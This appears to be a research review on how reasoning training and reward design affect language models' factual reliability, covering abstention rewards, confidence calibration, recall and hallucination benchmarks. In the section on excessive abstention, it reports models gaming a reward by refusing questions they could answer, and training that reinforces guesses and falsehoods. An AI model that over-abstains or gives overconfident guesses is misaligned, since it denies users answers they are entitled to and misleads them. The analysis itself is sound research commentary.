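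Wei and colleagues measure truthfulness as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For Llama with documents, the three-level reward lowered the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points and the share of right answers by 7.8 points compared with the two-level reward, so truthfulness rose by 21.1 points. The model attempted only 63% of the questions under the three-level reward, but nearly all under the two-level reward.

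The tradeoff was better without documents. Llama's rate of wrong answers fell by 42.8 percentage points, while its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7. The share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 37% to 60%. This share would have stayed at 37% if the model had abstained at random, so it had some ability to identify questions it was likely to get wrong.

The team also varied the reward for abstaining. A reward of −0.5 lowers the threshold for answering to 25%, and a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained more often as the reward rose, as expected. Its abstention rate was 15.4% at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5, while its rate of wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%.

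Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But their truthfulness score also counts an abstention as 0, so it uses the same values as the reward that scored best. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how serious errors are in the intended use.

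### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing a threshold during training, a developer can train the model to say how sure it is and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

reward = c − (q − c)²

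The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for judging probability forecasts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 90%, its expected reward is 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81), or −0.27. If it states 30%, its expected reward is 0.09. A model that states its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p², the highest possible for that answer. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

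Some penalties for bad forecasts lack the second property. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues show that penalties with a suitable upper limit avoid this problem.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on questions paired with passages, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. Accuracy was 63.0% after ordinary training and 62.1% with the confidence reward. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the confidence reward. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer and was right 63% of the time would also have an error of 0.37.

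On average across six other sets of questions, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, ordinary training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the confidence reward lowered it to 0.21. These averages include mathematics and science questions, so they do not show how much calibration improved on recall alone. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on entropy, using factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

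A confidence reward does not stop a model from guessing, because a blind guess at a birthday still scores slightly above zero if the model reports about 0.3% confidence. The benefit of reporting confidence depends on whether the user sees the number and acts on it.

### Guessing without a reasoning trace

The incentive to guess depends only on how the reward treats the final answer, so it would exist even if models wrote no reasoning traces. Fine-tuning can also lead models to guess. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their two models directly on the correct answers, without reinforcement learning, both stopped abstaining altogether, and their closed-book error rates rose to 75.2% for Llama and 78.7% for Qwen.

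A penalty for wrong answers likewise does little to remove false statements from traces, because it depends only on the final answer. Training also still reinforces lucky guesses. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the right rollout has an advantage of 2.12 under the three-level reward, compared with 2.65 under the two-level one. The penalty helps mainly by making guesses less common, so training has fewer lucky ones to reinforce.

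The two problems can also make each other worse. In a long trace, a model can invent support for a guess, as in the example from gpt-oss-20b. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, models chose "None of the above" 7.23 points less often after training that rewarded a falsehood.

### Too much abstention

Training can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. Hao Peng of the University of Illinois warns that models trained to say "I don't know" are likely to game the reward (KRWG, 2026, summarizing an article in *Science*). They could, for example, abstain on anything that looks difficult.

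Fine-tuning provides the clearest example of excessive abstention. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has failed to answer. In their version, these were questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The resulting Llama model declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions, and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The model trained with the three-level reward declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

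But the three-level reward did produce heavy abstention on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Without documents, Qwen attempted only about 9% of the questions. It answered 3.6% of all questions correctly, compared with 7.9% before training and 13.2% with the two-level reward. Abstaining made sense under the reward because most of Qwen's attempts would have been wrong, but the model gave less than half as many right answers as it had before training.

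Abstention can also become self-sustaining. If all eight rollouts abstain, their rewards are equal, so GRPO makes no change, just as when all eight are wrong. If a model has stored a fact but retrieves it in only one attempt out of four, its chance of being right is below the 50% threshold, so the three-level reward encourages it to abstain. The right answer still gets a larger advantage than abstention, but if abstention becomes common first, the right answer may appear too rarely for training to reinforce it.

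No single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A threshold strict enough for the elevator would make a model needlessly cautious about acronyms. The model could adjust if users stated in the question how harmful an error would be, but the researchers acknowledge that users rarely do this.

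## How reasoning and outcome rewards improve recall

Language models store many facts that they fail to state when asked. Generating a reasoning trace, or training with a reward for correct answers, can help a model recall these facts. This effect is the basis of the strongest argument that these methods do not harm factual reliability, but most of the supporting experiments count correct answers and give less information about errors.

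### Facts that models store but fail to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* separates storage from recall by testing 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. For example, one fact might be that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. In the storage test, the model sees the article's text before the word "Boardwalk" and must either complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing name, without thinking first. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's replies to either task are correct.

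In the recall test, the model answers four questions without being given the article. Two ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk, each worded differently. To pass, the model must answer each question correctly more than half the time. The researchers ran the test with and without thinking.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. With thinking, they failed on 11–12%. Among reasoning models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without thinking, compared with 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. This suggests that thinking mainly retrieves stored facts. The questions were simple and should not require much inference from other facts, although inference could explain some of the difference,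 since a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Thinking added 11.3 points in the first group and 20.1 in the second. Questions that reversed the order of the article, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk, were also harder to answer directly, and thinking improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on these questions, compared with 12 on the others. Reversed questions were not harder for the models in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce.

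The gap between storage and recall is partly due to the scoring. A model needs to pass only one of two storage tasks but all four recall questions. If it passed each recall question 90% of the time, independently, it would pass all four only 66% of the time and appear unable to recall about a third of its facts. The failure rate of 25–33% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary questions. The benefit of thinking does not depend on this imbalance, because the researchers used the same four questions with and without thinking.

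### Reasoning on and off in the same model

*Thinking to Recall* compares answers from the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, using three models that allow this: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The researchers asked the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

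The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k is large, it detects correct answers that a model gives only rarely. If a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, its pass@1 on that question is 2%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. The advantage often grew as k increased, which suggests that reasoning brought out answers the model would otherwise almost never give. The advantage was no larger on multi-step questions than on simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

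More varied guessing can also raise pass@k, though it is unlikely to explain the whole gain. If a question asks for a year in the twentieth century, a model that guesses a different year each time will be right once in 100 attempts. But accuracy on a single answer rose too, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that thinking made reasoning models give the correct answer more consistently.

### Extra computation without content

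*Thinking to Recall* investigates why reasoning helps by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original trace. With only this filler, the model's accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%.

A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so filler gives it more computation before it has to answer. The improvement might instead come simply from having reasoning mode on. The researchers tested this by including the filler sentence only once, and the model did worse than when the sentence was repeated to the full length.

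In one example, the model was asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. Yet in its reasoning trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not perform. It also answered 2018 after the full-length filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

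On SimpleQA Verified, pass@k generally improved as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer thinking rarely made models more accurate on factual questions.

Filler accounts for much of the gain on a single answer. In another test in the study, the same model's accuracy with ordinary reasoning was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly higher than with filler. Across many samples, however, no amount of filler helped as much as real reasoning traces. The filler, "Let me think.", contains no factual claims, so a model can get part of the benefit of reasoning without the potential harm of writing statements that training might teach it to believe.

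### Related facts as cues

The content of a trace can also help. The researchers used a language model to extract the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned in its traces. They removed facts already given in the question and any statement that revealed the correct answer or the answer Gemini had chosen. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts and asked the question again.

The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length, with reasoning on or off. On EntityQuestions, with reasoning on, the short list of facts worked as well as a full reasoning trace. The researchers call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

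One example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed Birendra from the list and gave the model the remaining nine kings with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly. When filler text of the same length replaced the list, it named the seventh king. Association may not fully explain the list's effect, because an ordered list of nine kings also indicates which position to fill.

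### False facts in the trace

A model that supplies its own cues can supply false ones. The researchers checked each extracted fact with a web search and classed a trace as clean if every fact was correct. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted the success rate of traces with a false fact against that of clean traces and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would suggest no difference, and the slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes through zero, a slope of 0.84 means that a question answered correctly in 50% of clean traces is answered correctly in about 42% of traces with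 a false fact. The gap was smaller in this comparison but remained. This does not prove that the false facts caused the errors, since a trace that starts on the wrong subject is likely to contain both.

If rollouts without false facts succeed more often, false facts must be more common in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 rollouts contain a false fact, and that 21 of those and 25 of the other 50 end in a correct answer. False facts then appear in 21 of the 46 correct rollouts (46%) and 29 of the 54 wrong ones (54%). GRPO gives negative net credit to anything more common in wrong rollouts, so it should slightly discourage false statements overall. It can still reinforce particular falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal found this for the falsehoods they took from correct rollouts.

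The researchers also estimated that using only clean traces that mention facts would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. They suggest rewarding such traces during training.

### Smaller gains on obscure facts

The benefit is much smaller on obscure facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each in Arabic and English. They sampled eight answers per question and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct. Thinking raised the share of facts known to Gemma-4-12B from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

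They also recorded wrong answers and abstentions separately. The table shows results for the Arabic questions. It leaves out questions for which a model gave too few complete answers in at least one of its settings.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, thinking off | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, thinking on | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% | 1,006 |
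| gpt-oss-120B, low effort | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% | 82 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium effort | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% | 370 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% | 1,499 |

More thinking reduced the share of wrong answers for both models in the table. Zhao and colleagues found that it increased that share for several models on SimpleQA, where most of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. The models in the table rarely declined even with less thinking, so there were few abstentions to turn into guesses. The high-effort figures are probably too favorable, because gpt-oss-120b often ran out of tokens before answering and the table leaves out many of those questions.

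Aijaz and colleagues conclude that most of the unknown facts are missing from the models, partly because the models never answered 91–98% of them correctly in eight samples. Eight samples are too few to show this, because a model that gives the right answer 2% of the time would miss it in all eight about 85% of the time. The study also did not test whether the models had stored the facts, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* did. Missing knowledge is still a plausible explanation for much of the result, since that paper found that even the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 23% of a more familiar set of facts.

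The average benefit across models is also modest. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), thinking improved factual accuracy in 18 of 30 comparisons, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. The changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper attributes the losses largely to more frequent refusals. The benefit was greatest on moderately hard questions and vanished on the hardest, which is consistent with the idea that thinking retrieves stored facts but cannot add new ones.

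### Training models to reason about facts

The studies above change how an already trained model answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to improve recall itself. They first found that gpt-oss-20b scored 45.2% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Telling the model to think step by step raised the score slightly, to 61.2%, but did not help on mathematics, so they inferred that the model did not yet reason about facts as well as it could.

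They then trained the model on TriviaQA with a method similar to GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. An exact match with the reference answer earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the reference earned 0.5, and anything else earned 0. The model lost 0.1 points for using the wrong format, but the content of its trace did not affect the reward.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned the original model on its own traces that led to correct answers. The table shows the share of correct answers. StrategyQA required an exact match. For every other set, another model first extracted a single answer from each response.

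| Questions | Before training | Fine-tuned on correct traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA alone improved results on every dataset, though the change on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose far more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase came from the model giving answers in the expected form.

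Fine-tuning on the correct answers alone, with a placeholder in place of the reasoning trace, produced models that scored at most 26.3% on TriviaQA, well below the original model's score without reasoning. Fine-tuning on answers without traces could therefore make recall worse.

Reasoning traces were slightly longer after reinforcement learning, averaging 107 tokens on TriviaQA instead of 94, but Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the reasoning. Often the model reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model generated Rabindranath Tagore as a candidate, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling.

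In another trace, the trained model was asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. It guessed Mexico, then Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia, before returning to Mexico, the correct answer. This trace would receive full reward in training. Better recall is therefore compatible with the memorization that Atmakuru and Goyal found.

### Training without a reasoning trace

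Outcome rewards can improve recall even when the model does not reason. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) told three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer each question with only a short answer and no explanation. They trained the models using GRPO, with five rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set, so that the models could not do well on the test by memorizing those facts.

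| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain in accuracy was about 27% across all twelve combinations, or about 36% without SimpleQA, where accuracy barely changed. Training also raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions by about 15 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and prompting the original models to reason step by step both produced much smaller gains.

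Part of the measured gain came from answers becoming easier to grade. The team used a language model as the judge and had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. People accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8, while the judge accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected some that people accepted, 11 from before training and 5 from after. The samples are small, but they suggest that recall improved less than the table shows.

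Training mostly increased the likelihood of answers the models could already produce. One or two samples from a trained model often matched 16 or 32 from the original. With 256 samples, the original models nearly caught up. On Natural Questions test questions that a model had initially got wrong, the trained model gave the right answer about 52% of the time if that answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training. If the answer had never appeared, the trained model still gave it in 6–13% of cases.

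### Wrong answers and abstentions

Neither training study reports wrong answers and abstentions separately. Both gave "I don't know" the same reward as an error, and both counted only correct answers in their tests. Yang and colleagues also discouraged abstention from the start by telling the models to reply with a single answer.

The accuracy figures limit how much wrong answers can have increased. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment, the share of TriviaQA questions without a correct answer fell from 39.9% to 30.0%, so wrong answers could have become more common only if the original model had abstained on more than 9.9% of the questions. On SimpleQA, it would have needed to abstain on only more than 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model often abstains on SimpleQA questions when it thinks briefly, so training could have added many wrong answers there without changing accuracy much.

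Wei and colleagues counted wrong answers separately when they used a similar reward, and found that these increased more than right answers in closed-book tests. But if a model almost never abstains before training, an increase in right answers must reduce the number of wrong ones.

### The conflict over hard questions

Yang and colleagues also asked which training questions produce the gain. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model and grouped the questions by how many answers were correct. They then trained separate models on equal-sized sets from three groups, using TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

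| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share of the full gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3–64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The questions that the model never answered correctly made up about 18% of the training data, but they were the most useful group. Training on a mixture of the first two groups gave the full gain. The team therefore recommends prioritizing questions that the model rarely answers correctly.

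A model can learn from such questions because it may still be able to answer them after failing 128 times. A model that answers correctly 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of getting all 128 samples wrong. Training makes eight passes through the data with five rollouts per question, which gives the model 40 more attempts and an 18% chance of at least one success, even if it hasn't improved. GRPO gives a single correct rollout in a group of five an advantage of 2, compared with −0.5 for each wrong one. As the model's general recall improves, correct rollouts become more common and give training more to reinforce.

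Atmakuru and Goyal reach the opposite judgment, that hard factual questions do the most harm. Their models learned falsehoods most strongly from hard questions. They argue that hard questions are useful in mathematics because a rare success contains a strategy worth learning, but that simple recall involves no such strategy.

Both sets of results can be right, because the large advantage of a rare correct rollout reinforces any false statements in its trace along with its answer. The models trained by Yang and colleagues wrote no traces, so training could reinforce almost nothing except the answer. Their finding that hard questions improve recall shows that models can learn something from these questions, even if it is not a strategy, but it does not show that the questions are harmless when the model also writes a long trace.

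The two studies also define hard questions differently. Atmakuru and Goyal could extract falsehoods only from questions with at least one correct rollout in eight. That rate is about 16 in 128, which falls in the middle group of the table above. A question with a 0.5% success rate would produce a correct rollout in only 4% of groups of eight, so the other study's hardest questions would rarely appear in Atmakuru and Goyal's analysis.

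Lucky guesses are also more likely on QuALITY, which gives four options per question, than on the open questions Yang and colleagues used. A rare correct answer to a hard question is therefore more likely to reflect a stored fact when the question is open.

A single experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would sample many answers to each open question before training and group the questions by success rate, as Yang and colleagues did. They would then train copies of one model on equally large sets from each group, some with reasoning traces and some without. They would give every copy the same test questions and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They should test each copy with and without thinking, because models trained without traces may lose the benefit of thinking.

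To measure learned falsehoods fairly, researchers would need to choose the statements before training. They could have the original model write traces for all the training questions, then collect true and false statements from traces with correct final answers and from traces with wrong ones. Testing every copy of the model on the same list would avoid selecting only the falsehoods that training rewarded. The researchers should also track new falsehoods that appear during training and include statements about unrelated subjects to measure general drift.

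Developers could leave out reasoning traces if training on hard questions alone improved recall as much and taught the model fewer falsehoods. If the improvement depended on the traces, developers would have to weigh the extra correct answers against the falsehoods learned, or find a way to reward the answer without also rewarding false statements that precede it.

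## Whether reasoning training has made released models less reliable on facts

The sixth premise is that models trained to reason give users less reliable answers. Tests of released models provide direct evidence on this, because they measure the combined effect of any better recall and any added errors and guesses. But researchers count errors differently, and most of the models they compare differ in more than reasoning training.

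### Ways of counting errors

Three measures are common for short questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. The testing company Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate" for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions launched in October 2026. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined.

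For long answers, researchers instead split the text into separate factual claims, check each one, and report either the number of false claims or their share of the total.

The table shows how these measures can rank the same two models differently. It uses invented figures for 100 short questions and one long answer per model.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 60, 32, 8 | 30, 35, 35 |
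| Accuracy | 60% | 30% |
| Error rate | 32% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% | 35 ÷ 70 = 50% |
| Claims in the long answer | 40 | 10 |
| False claims | 4 | 2 |
| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 20% |

Model A has higher accuracy and a lower error rate, but also a higher hallucination rate. The long answer has a smaller share of false claims, but twice as many in total.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model makes no new errors. Suppose a model answers 40 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly and declines 30. Training then helps it recall the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined. It still makes 30 errors, but the number of questions it does not answer correctly falls from 60 to 40, so its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 75%. A reasoning model that recalls more facts can therefore look less reliable on this measure than the model it replaced.

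A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, had the lowest rate of any model listed by Artificial Analysis in June 2026. Its 1% rate shows that it rarely guessed.

Developers' error rates for long answers also depend on whether they count claims or responses. Aigazine reports both rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a document describing how the company tested the model. With thinking on, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Longer responses have more chances to contain an error. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 5% of responses with 7 claims would contain an error, compared with 15% of responses with 20 claims.

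### Accuracy by training pipeline

In 2025, Yao and colleagues compared released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and grouped them by training method. The table shows accuracy for nine of their twelve pairs.

| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Cold start and reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
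| Cold start and reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
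| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distillation only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with the full pipeline did better than their counterparts on both sets of questions. All three models trained by reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA. Average accuracy across the two sets fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points for all five distilled models. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full pipeline generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

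The pairs are too different to support that conclusion firmly. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, so they could not hold the data or the amount of training constant. The models with the full pipeline were their developers' main products, and at least DeepSeek's training covered much more than mathematics. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone were mostly research projects aimed at mathematics and similar tasks. The difference may therefore come from the range of training questions rather than the cold start. Yang, Zang and colleagues improved recall with reinforcement learning on factual questions and no cold start on reasoning traces, so a cold start does not appear to be necessary for improving recall.

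Some pairs are also poor tests of the effect of training. The two Qwen3-32B results come from the same weights, so the difference between them measures the effect of thinking before answering. DeepSeek-V3 was not R1's starting point, and which of the two is more reliable depends on the benchmark. Li and Ng found R1 less reliable than V3 on three other sets of questions.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, abstentions and unfinished responses. MiMo's drop on TriviaQA from 45.4% to 15.5% shows that the trained model gave far fewer right answers, but it doesn't show that the model gave more false ones.

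### Repetition, contradiction and calibration

Yao and colleagues also looked for two patterns in the reasoning models' failures. In "flaw repetition", a model keeps restating a faulty idea in different words, sometimes until it runs out of space. In "think-answer mismatch", the model's final answer contradicts its reasoning trace.

In an extreme case of repetition, DeepMath-Zero was asked what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear. It wrote an invented quotation repeatedly and never gave an answer. In an example of mismatch between trace and answer, a distilled model was asked who founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace, with some doubt, then named Fred Hager in its answer. The study lists Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so the trace was wrong too.

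A language model judged how often each pattern occurred among the failed responses. The first figure in each cell is for SimpleQA and the second for TriviaQA.

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition | Think-answer mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Cold start and reinforcement learning | 5.6%, 5.8% | 1.0%, 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8%, 14.7% | 4.6%, 4.3% |
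| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation only | 9.7%, 17.9% | 1.0%, 1.7% |

These patterns explain only a minority of the failures. Even for DeepMath-Zero on SimpleQA, they occurred in at most 22.4% of failures. The comparison also uses just one model for each kind of training, and the models differ in size.

Large changes to the weights do not explain the drops in accuracy either. DeepMath-Zero's weights changed, on average, less than one-hundredth as much as GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost 3. Small changes can still greatly affect behavior, but this result makes it less likely that training overwrote many stored facts. DeepMath-Zero may still store many of the facts it no longer states.

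To measure calibration, Yao and colleagues had each model answer every TriviaQA question ten times. They used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for another distilled model.

This measure depends on how consistently a model answers, which may differ from the confidence it expresses to a user. The increase for DeepMath-Zero does agree with Damani and colleagues' finding that rewarding only correctness worsens calibration.

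The study's other evidence about uncertainty is unusable. Yao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Nine of the ten probe accuracies they report are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies, probably because of a copying error. For MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, for example, both are 15.5%, far below the 50% a yes-or-no classifier would get by guessing at random.

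### Successive generations of reasoning models

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lent support to the worry that reasoning models hallucinate more. As Yao and colleagues note, OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than o1, an older and less capable model. The comparison showed that a model could become better at reasoning and worse on a test of factual reliability, but it could not isolate the effect of reasoning training because both were reasoning models.

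OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on conversations that users of the company's earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The improvement was especially large when the models did very little reasoning.

The selection of conversations may favor the newer model. OpenAI chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so a new model with the same overall error rate but different weaknesses would tend to do better. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, since the models may differ in their pre-training and in other ways. But if the gains were largest with little reasoning, longer reasoning traces alone cannot explain them.

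Independent tests cover more companies. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the top results are still much better than before. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Around the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

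These scores give an estimate of how often two of the models were wrong. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's other figures in the table can be calculated from its net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
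| Declined or answered in part | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. The net score weights right and wrong answers equally, so Gemini scores higher.

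Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the high scores. Across 86 models, the average difference between net scores on the published and private questions was only 0.2 points.

The leading models are reasoning models run at high effort settings, so the rise in scores contradicts the claim that reasoning training must leave a model unreliable on facts. These models might still be more reliable without that training, because the rise could be due to the many other changes developers made between 2025 and 2026, which may have included training models specifically to abstain. Testing this would require comparing two versions of the same model, one with the reasoning training and one without.

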